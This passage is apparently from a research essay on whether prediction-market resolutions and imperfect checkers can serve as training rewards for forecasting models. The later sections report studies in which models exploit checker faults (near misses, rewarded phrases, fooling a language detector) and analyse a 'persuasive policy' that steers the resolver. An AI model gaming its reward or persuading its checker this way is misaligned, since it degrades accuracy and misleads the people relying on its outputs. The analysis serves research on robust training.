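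Galaxy suspects that Polymarket is drifting towards that game. The platform's notes are officially only guidance, but Galaxy says the token holders treat them as binding and have never overturned one. Traders then have to predict how Polymarket will read its own rules, as well as what will happen in the world.

The dispute was over which of two dates counted, as in the invented central bank example. The company's chairman, Michael Saylor, had already said that it would probably sell some bitcoin to pay a dividend. Suppose a model gave a 0.9 chance of a sale by 31 May based on his statement. Its Brier reward would be 0.99 if the question resolved Yes, but only 0.19 under the actual ruling of No. A scheme that trains on settled Polymarket questions, like that of Afifi and colleagues, would penalise a good forecast if it included this question.

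### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

Two platforms can also settle the same event differently. Traders on Polymarket and its US competitor Kalshi bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in Bad Bunny's halftime show at the February 2026 Super Bowl. According to the law firm Steptoe, she danced briefly in the background and mouthed lyrics, but had no microphone and did not audibly sing.

Polymarket resolved its market Yes, treating her live presence as a performance under its rules. Kalshi decided that the case was ambiguous, although its rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". It used a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities its rules do not address. It froze trading and paid both sides at the last price, which was 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share.

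Steptoe's figure of about $57 million traded on this question is too high. It adds more than $10 million on Polymarket to $47.3 million on Kalshi, but the Kalshi total covers bets on every possible performer. Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi declined to say how much of that total was on Cardi B.

Some of the disagreement was about facts. Front Office Sports wrote that Cardi B was dancing and singing, whereas CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* reported that it was unclear whether she sang. Someone standing next to her could probably have settled that. But if she only mouthed the words, Kalshi still had to decide whether that counted as singing, a question of definition that no recording could settle. The newsletter nexteventhorizon, in *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime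 Show*, noted that millions of dollars were still changing hands on Kalshi more than half an hour after the show. Since the performance was over, traders were now forecasting Kalshi's decision.

The two rulings may not conflict, because each platform applied its own rules. A resolver judges a claim by the criteria attached to it, so a model given only the headline question would get different labels for the same event depending on the platform.

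Kalshi's payout is also an odd outcome to train on. Suppose a training scheme recorded the outcome as 0.26, the price of a Yes share when trading stopped. A forecast of 0.26 would get a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecast of 1 would score 0.55 and a forecast of 0 would score 0.07. The scheme would reward the model for guessing the final trading price, regardless of what Cardi B did.

Kalshi's ruling is the closest of these to the choice of the sergeant who may pick any five men, because the clause let Kalshi decide the settlement once it had found an ambiguity. Outside standards still applied. One trader complained to the federal regulator that the settlement broke commodity trading law, and sought about $3,700.

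### Zelensky's suit

President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had mostly worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Polymarket ran a market on whether he would wear a suit before July 2025. Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July* (2025) gives the rules in full. The market would resolve Yes if authentic photographs or video taken and released between 22 May and 30 June showed him in a suit. The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting".

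On 24 June Zelensky attended a NATO event in The Hague in a matching black jacket and trousers with a collared shirt. The BBC and Reuters called it a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet*, but some traders argued that it was not formal enough. InGame (2025) reported that the designer called it a suit, "though not a traditional one". Token holders were much less divided, and 93.25% of their vote on the dispute of 4 July went to No. The market resolved No on 8 July.

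Published figures for the amount traded differ. InGame gives $237 million and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives $242 million, while Struct, which tracks the trades, lists $275 million and 8,800 traders.

Photographs showed everyone what Zelensky had worn. If the question was about clothing, the outfit was a borderline case of a "suit", and a resolver could reasonably have decided either way. Considering the question's purpose does not help much. Traders may have wanted to know whether he would return to conventional formal dress, which favours No, or whether he would give up military clothes, which favours Yes.

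But the rules named news reports as the source, so the question was arguably what credible outlets had called the outfit, which is mostly a matter of fact. Two major news organisations had called it a suit, which makes No hard to defend unless enough other outlets disagreed to prevent a consensus. An earlier Polymarket question, preserved in Struct's *Zelenskyy puts on a suit* (2025), had used the images themselves as its source, so token holders had to look at his clothes and decide. Anyone who settled the June dispute by looking at his clothes was answering that earlier question.

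Defenders of the ruling cited precedent as well as the criteria. Polymarket Guide notes that Yes never traded above 20 cents in the final period, and that prices were in line with earlier resolutions. But the prices show only that traders expected the token holders to vote No, which traders could predict even if the token holders kept making the same mistake.

### Where persuasion gets in

When a resolver is finding facts, someone can mislead it with bad evidence, such as a forged photograph. But the question still has a true answer, and other people can look for better evidence. The harder that evidence is to find, the more room there is for persuasion. A company's sale of bitcoin leaves records, whereas a secret meeting may leave only the accounts of the people who were there.

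A resolver has the least discretion when applying a clear rule. If the rule requires something to happen before 30 June, an event on 2 July doesn't count. Some platforms try to make a rule clear by tying it to a single source, but then errors in that source can lead to a wrong decision. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes a market on whether Elon Musk's cost-cutting department would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts, as measured by the total on a particular website. The website showed more than $3 billion, but Protos reports that the total rested on false claims by the department. Whoever controls such a number can decide the result without having to persuade the resolver.

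Gaps leave the most room for judgment, because a good resolver has to listen to arguments about purpose, precedent and fairness to fill them. With weak discretion, some answers are still better than others, as when a sergeant has to choose the most experienced men, though it may be hard to show that a particular answer is wrong. With strong discretion, there is no correct answer. Rewards based on such rulings can teach a model what the resolver tends to choose but not which claims are true, so the defeat claim succeeds here.

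People can also try to persuade the resolver where the rules have no gap. Someone who would lose under a clear rule can argue that the rule is unclear or that it contains an unwritten condition. The Strategy ruling suggests that this can work even when the criteria are only three sentences long and the company has confirmed the sale.

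## How often resolutions are contested or wrong

Traders disputed how questions about Strategy's bitcoin, Cardi B and Zelensky's suit were resolved, but most questions settle without a dispute. If nearly all of those also settle correctly, the resolver regress matters little for most outcome-based rewards. Polymarket is a good place to check because its procedure leaves a public record of every objection to a result.

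### How Polymarket settles a question

Polymarket settles questions through UMA, the outside service behind the token-holder votes. Polymarket's documentation describes the following steps.

1. Once the outcome seems clear, someone proposes a result and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the result, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
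3. If someone does dispute it, a second round starts with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, traders and token holders post evidence and argue on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
5. The token holders then vote, which takes about 48 hours. People with more tokens have more votes.

A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond. The token holders are not normally involved unless someone disputes the result, so the proposer may be the only person who has checked an undisputed result against the rules.

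According to the documentation, anyone can propose a result, but newer versions of the software can restrict proposals to an approved list (Nechepurenko 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). On the newest version in that study, a single blockchain address made 45% of the proposals in November 2025.

Some markets don't use the procedure. In a market on whether bitcoin will rise or fall during a particular hour, a Chainlink data feed supplies the prices at the start and end of the hour, and a program compares them. In October 2026 Polymarket announced a new system that can take results from UMA, Chainlink or other sources, and tentatively planned to use it for new markets from 2 November, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). The figures below predate that change.

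### How often someone objects

In May 2026 a Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of the platform's contracts lead to a vote. Blockchain records support this. Nechepurenko counted 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025 and 1,604 disputes, or 1.0%. Only 253 of those disputes, about 0.16% of all proposals, were against a replacement proposal, which is the kind of dispute that sends a question to a vote.

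Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) reported a lower figure for disputes in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They downloaded Polymarket's own data on 140,582 events in October 2025 and found 558 with a recorded dispute, or 0.4%. Their total includes events still open, which nobody had yet had a chance to dispute. The blockchain count is probably more complete.

Many disputes are only about timing. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,323 UMA voting records from before June 2026 by their final decision. The decision was "too early" in 54% of them, meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Another 25% ended in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". These records far outnumber the second disputes in Nechepurenko's count, so they probably include first disputes as well. Proposing a winner before a match is over is a mistake,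 but spotting it usually takes little judgment.

Traders disputed more than 1,150 bets in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing figures from the trading terminal Betmoar. Trading was also growing quickly, so the increase does not show that a typical question became more likely to be disputed.

### Who votes

The Wall Street Journal also compared UMA's voting records with Polymarket accounts. Over the previous year, it linked at least 60% of active voters directly to a Polymarket account. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. No rule prevents this. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

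The one-in-five figure is not a rate of corrupt rulings, because a voter with a stake may hold too few tokens to change the result. The figure could also be too low, since a voter can bet through an account that nobody has linked to them. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and blamed the complaints on a small number of traders who had lost money.

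One voter, known as Scout, told the newspaper that he routinely bet on the disputes he voted on. He had recently lost his place on a committee that votes on behalf of other token holders because of allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. He argued that voters with money at stake do better research, and that the others spend "five minutes max" on a question.

UMA also fines people who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters towards the correct answer. The fine pushes them towards whichever answer they expect the majority to choose, even if they think that answer is wrong.

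A language model that resolves questions for a training run has no bets to protect. But a scheme that takes its answers from Polymarket, like that of Afifi and colleagues, inherits any errors these voters make.

### Whether the rulings were right

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models with web search would reach the same decisions as UMA. They gave five models the 259 disputed questions that had a final result and told the models to use only information from before the ruling. Each model answered each question three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result most often, in 232 cases (89.58%), and a search version of GPT-4o agreed least often, in 71.43% of cases.

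These figures allow a rough estimate of how many results are still in doubt after the procedure has finished. Suppose that a ruling is doubtful whenever the best model disagreed with it, which happened in 27 of 259 cases, or 10.4%. Then:

share in doubt = share disputed × share of disputed results that the model rejects

With Wen and colleagues' count of disputes, this gives 0.40% × 10.4%, or about 0.04% of questions. The table also shows the result with the higher blockchain count and with the worst model.

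| Per 10,000 questions | Disputes as counted by Wen and colleagues | Disputes as counted by Nechepurenko |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 40 | 101 |
| In doubt, according to the best model | 4 | 10 |
| In doubt, according to the worst model | 11 | 29 |

Even the highest of these estimates is below 0.3%. If that figure measured the whole problem, a designer could reasonably ignore contested rulings on most subjects.

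But a model can agree with the voters and still be wrong. Both may trust the same mistaken article, and a model that found the ruling in its search results could have copied it. Liu and colleagues describe a March 2025 vote that settled a market as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, when no qualifying agreement existed. A model that matched this ruling would have scored a point for a wrong answer. And when a model disagreed with the voters, the model may have been wrong.

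Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict disputes from the rules and dates alone. Half of the 1,098 events in this test had led to a dispute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%. Wen and colleagues infer that clear wording makes little difference, and that disputes come mainly from later developments such as conflicting reports. Their result may only show that these models were bad at spotting unclear rules. But unclear rules are hard to spot in advance. The rule about Strategy's bitcoin, for example, looked clear until there was a sale to apply it to. A designer who removes badly worded questions before training will probably still miss some that later lead to disputes.

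### Results that nobody disputed

The estimate above also assumes that every undisputed result is correct. To dispute a wrong proposal, somebody has to notice it within two hours and risk $750. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* explains how Polymarket incorrectly settled a market on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers, and warns that the system depends on "someone" being "available to dispute any incorrect proposals".

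Some markets cannot record what happened, however careful the resolver is. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title but Polymarket's market allowed only one winner.

In Nechepurenko's data, 99.9% of first proposals on the newest version of the software in November 2025 matched the eventual result. This doesn't show that such errors are rare, because an unchallenged proposal becomes the result and so would match even if it were false. If 1% of undisputed results were wrong, there would be about 100 errors in every 10,000 questions, several times more than the table suggests.

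The way to find such errors is to check a random sample, whether or not anyone has complained. Bosse and colleagues did this for their own automated resolver. Their system wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 about events due by the end of the year, and resolved them in January 2026. The resolver used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, one of which had different instructions. The copies disagreed on 131 questions, which went to Claude Opus 4.5 as the tiebreaker. Where two of the three had agreed, Opus gave the same answer as those two 74% of the time.

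An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each, even with help from AI. The automated resolver had got four of them wrong: one false Yes, one false No, and two questions that it answered but should have annulled.

To estimate the error rate, Bosse and colleagues started from the assumption that every possible rate was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to the sample:

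(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%

The estimate comes from only 100 questions, so its 95% interval is wide, from 1.6% to 9.8%. It also depends on the expert's answers being correct. Still, even the low end is more than five times the highest estimate in the table. This gap shows how much a count of disputes could miss, but it doesn't show that Polymarket is more accurate, because the two figures come from different resolvers.

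Some of the resolver's errors came from treating a lack of reports as evidence that something hadn't happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports of such additions and wrongly concluded that there had been none. This reasoning works for a war, which newspapers would certainly report, but not for an entry in a government database. Three copies of one model are likely to make this mistake together, so their agreement gives little protection against it.

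The expert thought that 3 of the 100 questions should be annulled, which implies an estimated 3.9% of the full set. Bosse and colleagues compare this favourably with Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. But their interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to establish a difference. The automated resolver annulled only five questions, or 0.3% of the full set. At the expert's rate, it would have annulled nearly 60. In a training run, most of the questions it missed would have given the model a Yes or No to learn from when neither was justified.

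### Sports and politics

A model resolver's accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* tested a GPT-4o-based system on the results of Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 of trading. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models from different companies the same search results for Kalshi questions and combined their votes.

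| | Chainlink | Kota |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,660 | 1,189 |
| Accuracy overall | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |

Both tests used models that are now well out of date, and today's would probably do better. Accuracy here means agreement with the platform's own result. But weak models probably don't fully explain the gap between subjects. A football match has an official score that many outlets repeat, while a political question may depend on the order of several events or on whether a statement counts as an announcement. Chainlink found that its system struggled with questions like whether Elon Musk had posted about the cryptocurrency Dogecoin more than three times in March, partly because journalists rarely count such things.

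In Kota's test, the combined vote of three models was only one percentage point more accurate than the best single model, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The combined vote was much more reliable, at 97.87% accuracy, on the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

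In a second version of the test, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy fell to about 76%. Of the questions answered in both versions, the models got 117 right only without the discussion and 37 right only with it. Kota attributes this to models abandoning correct answers after reading confident but wrong reasoning from others. Nobody had tried to deceive them, and all three had the same evidence.

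### Where disputes gather

Counting the percentage of questions disputed gives a minor tennis match the same weight as a market on peace with Iran. Dina (2026) reported in June, in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, that the Iran market had attracted $345 million when traders disagreed about the word "permanent". The 558 disputed events in Wen and colleagues' data had a combined volume of $972 million, and the market on Zelensky's suit accounted for more than a fifth of it. Kota puts Polymarket's total volume in 2025 at more than $33 billion. The periods do not match exactly, but disputed events seem to make up very roughly 3% of trading, compared with 0.4% of events.

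This does not necessarily mean resolvers make more mistakes on big questions. Someone with $100,000 at stake has good reason to risk a $750 bond on a weak argument. Someone about to lose $20 may let an obvious error stand, so small markets could contain many undisputed errors.

Large markets give people more reason to interfere. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the tokens voters held at the time. In 24 of them, the possible gain from a false result was greater than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. UMA has no independent check on a vote once it is over, although The Wall Street Journal reports that Polymarket has overruled UMA in rare cases.

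A training set drawn from Polymarket may contain a larger share of disputed questions than the platform does. Afifi and colleagues filter questions by trading volume and price, which makes sense for teaching a model to forecast but removes many questions that nobody would bother to dispute.

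## A resolver that errs and a resolver that can be steered

If the resolver that Bosse and colleagues checked is typical, resolvers get roughly one question in twenty wrong. Whether that error rate supports the defeat claim depends on what causes the errors. Training can still work despite a surprising number of errors unrelated to the model's answer, but far fewer can ruin it if they depend on that answer.

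### Forecasts scored against a faulty record

The simplest faulty resolver makes mistakes at fixed rates, regardless of the question or the forecast. Let b be its false-positive rate, the share of events that did not happen but that it records as Yes. Youden's J is the rate at which a resolver accepts true claims minus the rate at which it accepts false ones. A perfect resolver has a J of 1. At 0 the resolver accepts true and false claims equally often, and below 0 it accepts false claims more often than true ones.

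Suppose an event has a true chance p. It can happen and the resolver can accept it, which has a probability of p(b + J). Or it can fail to happen and the resolver can record Yes by mistake, which has a probability of (1 − p)b. Together:

chance of a recorded Yes = p(b + J) + (1 − p)b = b + Jp

A model gets its best average Brier score by forecasting the probability that the resolver will record "yes", so training pulls its forecasts towards b + Jp instead of p, the probability of the event itself. With 5% errors each way, b is 0.05 and J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the model's estimate for a rate cut is 80%, its best forecast is then 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.77.

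| True chance | Best forecast with 5% errors each way | Best forecast if the resolver accepts 1% of false claims and misses 20% of true ones | Best forecast if the resolver tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

As long as J is above zero, more likely events still get higher forecasts, so these errors don't change how events are ranked. Rare errors also do little damage. If a model forecasts 0.77 when the true chance is 0.80, its expected Brier score, measured against what actually happens, is worse by 0.03², or 0.0009.

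Someone who knows the error rates can remove even this distortion. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) make honest forecasts best again by adjusting the score, subtracting a little of the score for the opposite outcome. With 5% errors each way, a forecast of 0.80 gets (0.95 × 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.64) / 0.90 = 0.007 if the recorded outcome is Yes, and 0.673 if it is No. If the bank did cut its rate, the recorded outcome is Yes 95% of the time, and the adjusted scores average 0.04, the same as with a perfect resolver. The method fails only when the two error rates add up to 1, because J is then zero and the record is unrelated to the truth.

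In practice, the designer doesn't know the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), which is about forecasting whether published research can be reproduced, describes finding these rates as the remaining challenge and estimates them from all the participants' predictions.

Fixed error rates are also a simplification. Kota and Chainlink both found that model resolvers do better on sport than on politics. Suppose a resolver makes 1% errors each way on sport and 10% on politics. A model rewarded on its rulings should then forecast 0.77 for a team with a 78% chance of winning and 0.74 for a bill with an 80% chance of passing. The model ranks the less likely event higher, although J is well above zero for both subjects.

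Some resolver mistakes are so regular that a model can learn to forecast them. Suppose a resolver that relies on news reports, like the one Bosse and colleagues tested, misses 60% of the additions to a US Treasury sanctions list and never records a false one. If an addition has a 90% chance, the chance of a recorded Yes is only 36%, and a model trained on enough of these questions will learn to forecast 36%. Its forecasts will then match the resolver's record but greatly understate the chance that the Treasury adds a name. Training has failed on these questions even though the model can't cause the mistakes and no one has persuaded the resolver of anything.

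### Does noise change where training ends up?

Noise affects the 1-or-0 rewards in mathematics and code in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average reward has the same form as the forecast above. A wrong answer earns b on average, and a right one earns b + J.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this advantage does over a whole training run. They studied GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each attempt with the group's average, as in the training by Turtel and colleagues. A resolver that gives everyone an undeserved b raises the average by the same amount, so b drops out of the comparison. In the simplest version of their model, with w as the share of wrong answers:

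rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Both are positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. A smaller positive J only makes training slower, which Rad and colleagues describe as "rate, not fate". With a J of 0.5, for instance, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a J of 1.

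The result assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, that the training steps are small, and that the model gets some answers right to begin with. Designers also often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. With that penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

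Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Tests decided whether the model's programs worked on 10,239 training problems, and the researchers flipped the verdicts at random at chosen rates. They trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps each time, and measured how many of 594 other problems it solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

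| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes when J is zero, as predicted. The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of its correct programs, but it lost almost all of its ability when the checker was slightly worse than a coin toss. The experiment can't confirm that noisy training eventually catches up, because the runs stopped while the noisy ones were still well behind. The type of error also matters, since accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J.

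### How much noise models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found even greater tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. That gives a J of only 0.2. The model's score on a standard test still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With rewards reversed on 50% of questions, J is zero, and the model learned nothing useful.

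But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the same work by Lv and colleagues. It collapsed when only 30% of rewards were wrong, according to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. J was 0.4, so the model should only have learned more slowly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar difference between models after replacing correct answers in the answer key with each model's most common wrong ones. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost the whole key was wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but did poorly on new problems.

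One explanation is that Qwen already knew most of the mathematics. Lv and colleagues also ran a version in which nobody checked the answers, and the model earned rewards for using phrases typical of careful reasoning. It peaked at 70.21%. If a model can get that far without being told which answers are right, the noisy rewards were probably drawing out an ability it had learned earlier, so its success is weak evidence that such rewards could teach it something new.

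The model's training data may even have included the test. Gupta and Joshi report that a closely related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of the test's problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced clear gains on these problems, while random or incorrect rewards produced little or no stable improvement.

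Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give better evidence of tolerance of wrong rewards, because they used a newer model, Qwen3 8B, and a programming task. With 20% of the rewards reversed, the model's scores late in training were within one percentage point of its scores without noise, and with 30% reversed they were within about two. Each average comes from a few runs, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

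Plesner and colleagues also found that the effect of wrong rewards depends on whether they are wrong together. In the runs above, an error reversed the verdicts on all eight attempts at a problem. The comparison between attempts was therefore usually correct and occasionally exactly backwards, so on average the correct comparisons outweighed the reversed ones. When they instead reversed the verdicts on 10% of attempts individually, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, although they ran this version only twice. Lv and colleagues had expected that errors on single attempts would hardly matter.

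In all the runs with reversed rewards, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model received a problem. A real checker with a blind spot makes the same errors every time, which gives the model a chance to find the blind spot.

### When the error depends on the answer

A model's policy is its way of answering. Suppose a model can learn either of two policies, and its resolver accepts 95% of true claims under both. With the honest policy, the model is right half the time, and the resolver accepts 5% of its false claims. With the persuasive policy, the model is right only 20% of the time, but it presents its false claims so well that the resolver accepts 60% of them.

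| | Honest policy | Persuasive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from true claims | 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 |
| Reward from false claims | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 |
| Total reward | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Youden's J | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Training favours the persuasive policy, which is right less than half as often as the other. J is positive for both policies, so a designer who measured it at any point would find that the resolver still rewards true claims more than false ones. The persuasive policy's reward is still b + J times its accuracy, or 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.20, but b has risen from 0.05 to 0.60. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, b made no difference because every attempt received it equally, whereas here the model can raise it by changing how it answers.

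The persuasive policy overtakes the honest one once the resolver accepts about 39% of its false claims, so it can win without fooling the resolver 60% of the time. If persuasion did not reduce accuracy, the best policy would be persuasive and still right half the time, which would earn 0.775. A steerable resolver therefore does the most harm when what persuades it also makes answers less accurate. For example, an answer may have room for a careful calculation or a confident story, but not both.

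The same problem appeared when Kenton and colleagues trained a model to convince a judge. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. If a system can steer its resolver, an outcome-based reward loses its main advantage over a judge.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors in a checker with errors that follow a pattern. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on long sums with decimals, which a program can always check correctly. They added one kind of error at a time to this perfect checker. They also kept the original version, so they could compare the reward each model received with the reward it should have received.

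They then tested the trained models on 500 new sums. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers written in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
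| Accepts anything with a word that goes with ordinary working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a word that goes with a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as earlier work had found. Systematic false negatives did too, because a model can learn to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejects. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned arithmetic, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

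Systematic false positives were worse. When the checker accepted near misses, both models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Every attempt at a sum then earned the same reward. GRPO and similar methods learn from differences in reward between attempts, so they had nothing left to learn from and accuracy plateaued. The checker was informative at first, but the models' shift to near misses drove its J close to zero.

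The two words in the last rows of the table had very different effects. Each model learned a whole style of answering that went with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answer. One style included ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, so the models still got many sums right. The other replaced the arithmetic with a method the models could not carry out, followed by a more or less arbitrary number, so rewarding it taught them to stop calculating and accuracy collapsed.

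To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. They first measured how common each phrase was in the model's answers and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases associated with worse answers led to collapse, while those associated with better answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with worse answers were harmless because the model stopped using them before rewards could reinforce them.

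Measuring the checker's error rate beforehand would not have predicted these results. One comparison tested a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number against one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made strictly fewer mistakes to begin with, but training went worse with it, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random also did less damage than one that accepted only near misses.

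An error also has to occur reliably for a model to exploit it. When the most harmful word triggered the checker's error only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word, and training was close to normal. A designer may therefore benefit from a resolver whose errors are hard to trigger consistently, even if it makes just as many of them.

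Egashira and colleagues then used the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into something more like a delay. To prevent collapse, they needed it every second step, which means still running half of the resource-intensive checks that the faulty checker was supposed to replace. In most cases the model kept using the trick but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker accepted every answer and the model learned only from the perfect checker's feedback.

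The delays, plateaus and collapses appeared again with a larger model, OLMo3-32B. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never produced the word that had ruined the other models, so it learned normally despite that fault. But when the checker accepted near misses, this model collapsed at most tolerances instead of levelling off. The same fault in a checker can therefore be harmless for one model and disastrous for another. Egashira and colleagues planted all the errors themselves, one or two at a time and on a simple task, which made them easy to study but perhaps easier to find than the faults of a real checker.

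### Checkers with faults of their own

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers checkers with faults that nobody planted, and some models find those faults. In one study of mathematics with a language model as the checker, five of ten training runs collapsed. In another, 94% of the model's outputs had become a single stock phrase that the checker accepted as a correct solution.

Other models don't learn to exploit a checker's faults. One set of Python exercises had tests that let some wrong programs through. These faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20, and the model did not exploit them more as training went on. When researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The model could not cause these errors,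 so its accuracy fell gradually. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it.

They use this to reconcile studies that seem to contradict each other. The researchers who say an imperfect checker is good enough mostly studied random reversals, while those who say noise is destructive studied wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

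The survey also shows why a designer should keep measuring a checker after training starts. One checker that worked without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Because this result compares different models rather than one model during training, Gupta and Joshi present it as a hypothesis that checkers with reference answers get worse during training. A checker's accuracy before training is at best a rough guide to how much it will improve a model. In one study, judges at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, and judges at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a far more accurate checker of mathematical answers raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

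Repairing a checker helps up to a point. One group searched for outputs that fooled their judge, trained the judge to reject them, and prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen. A new search found other outputs that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. By the calculation above, those rates might be too low for a model to increase its reward by using such outputs, but that depends on how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

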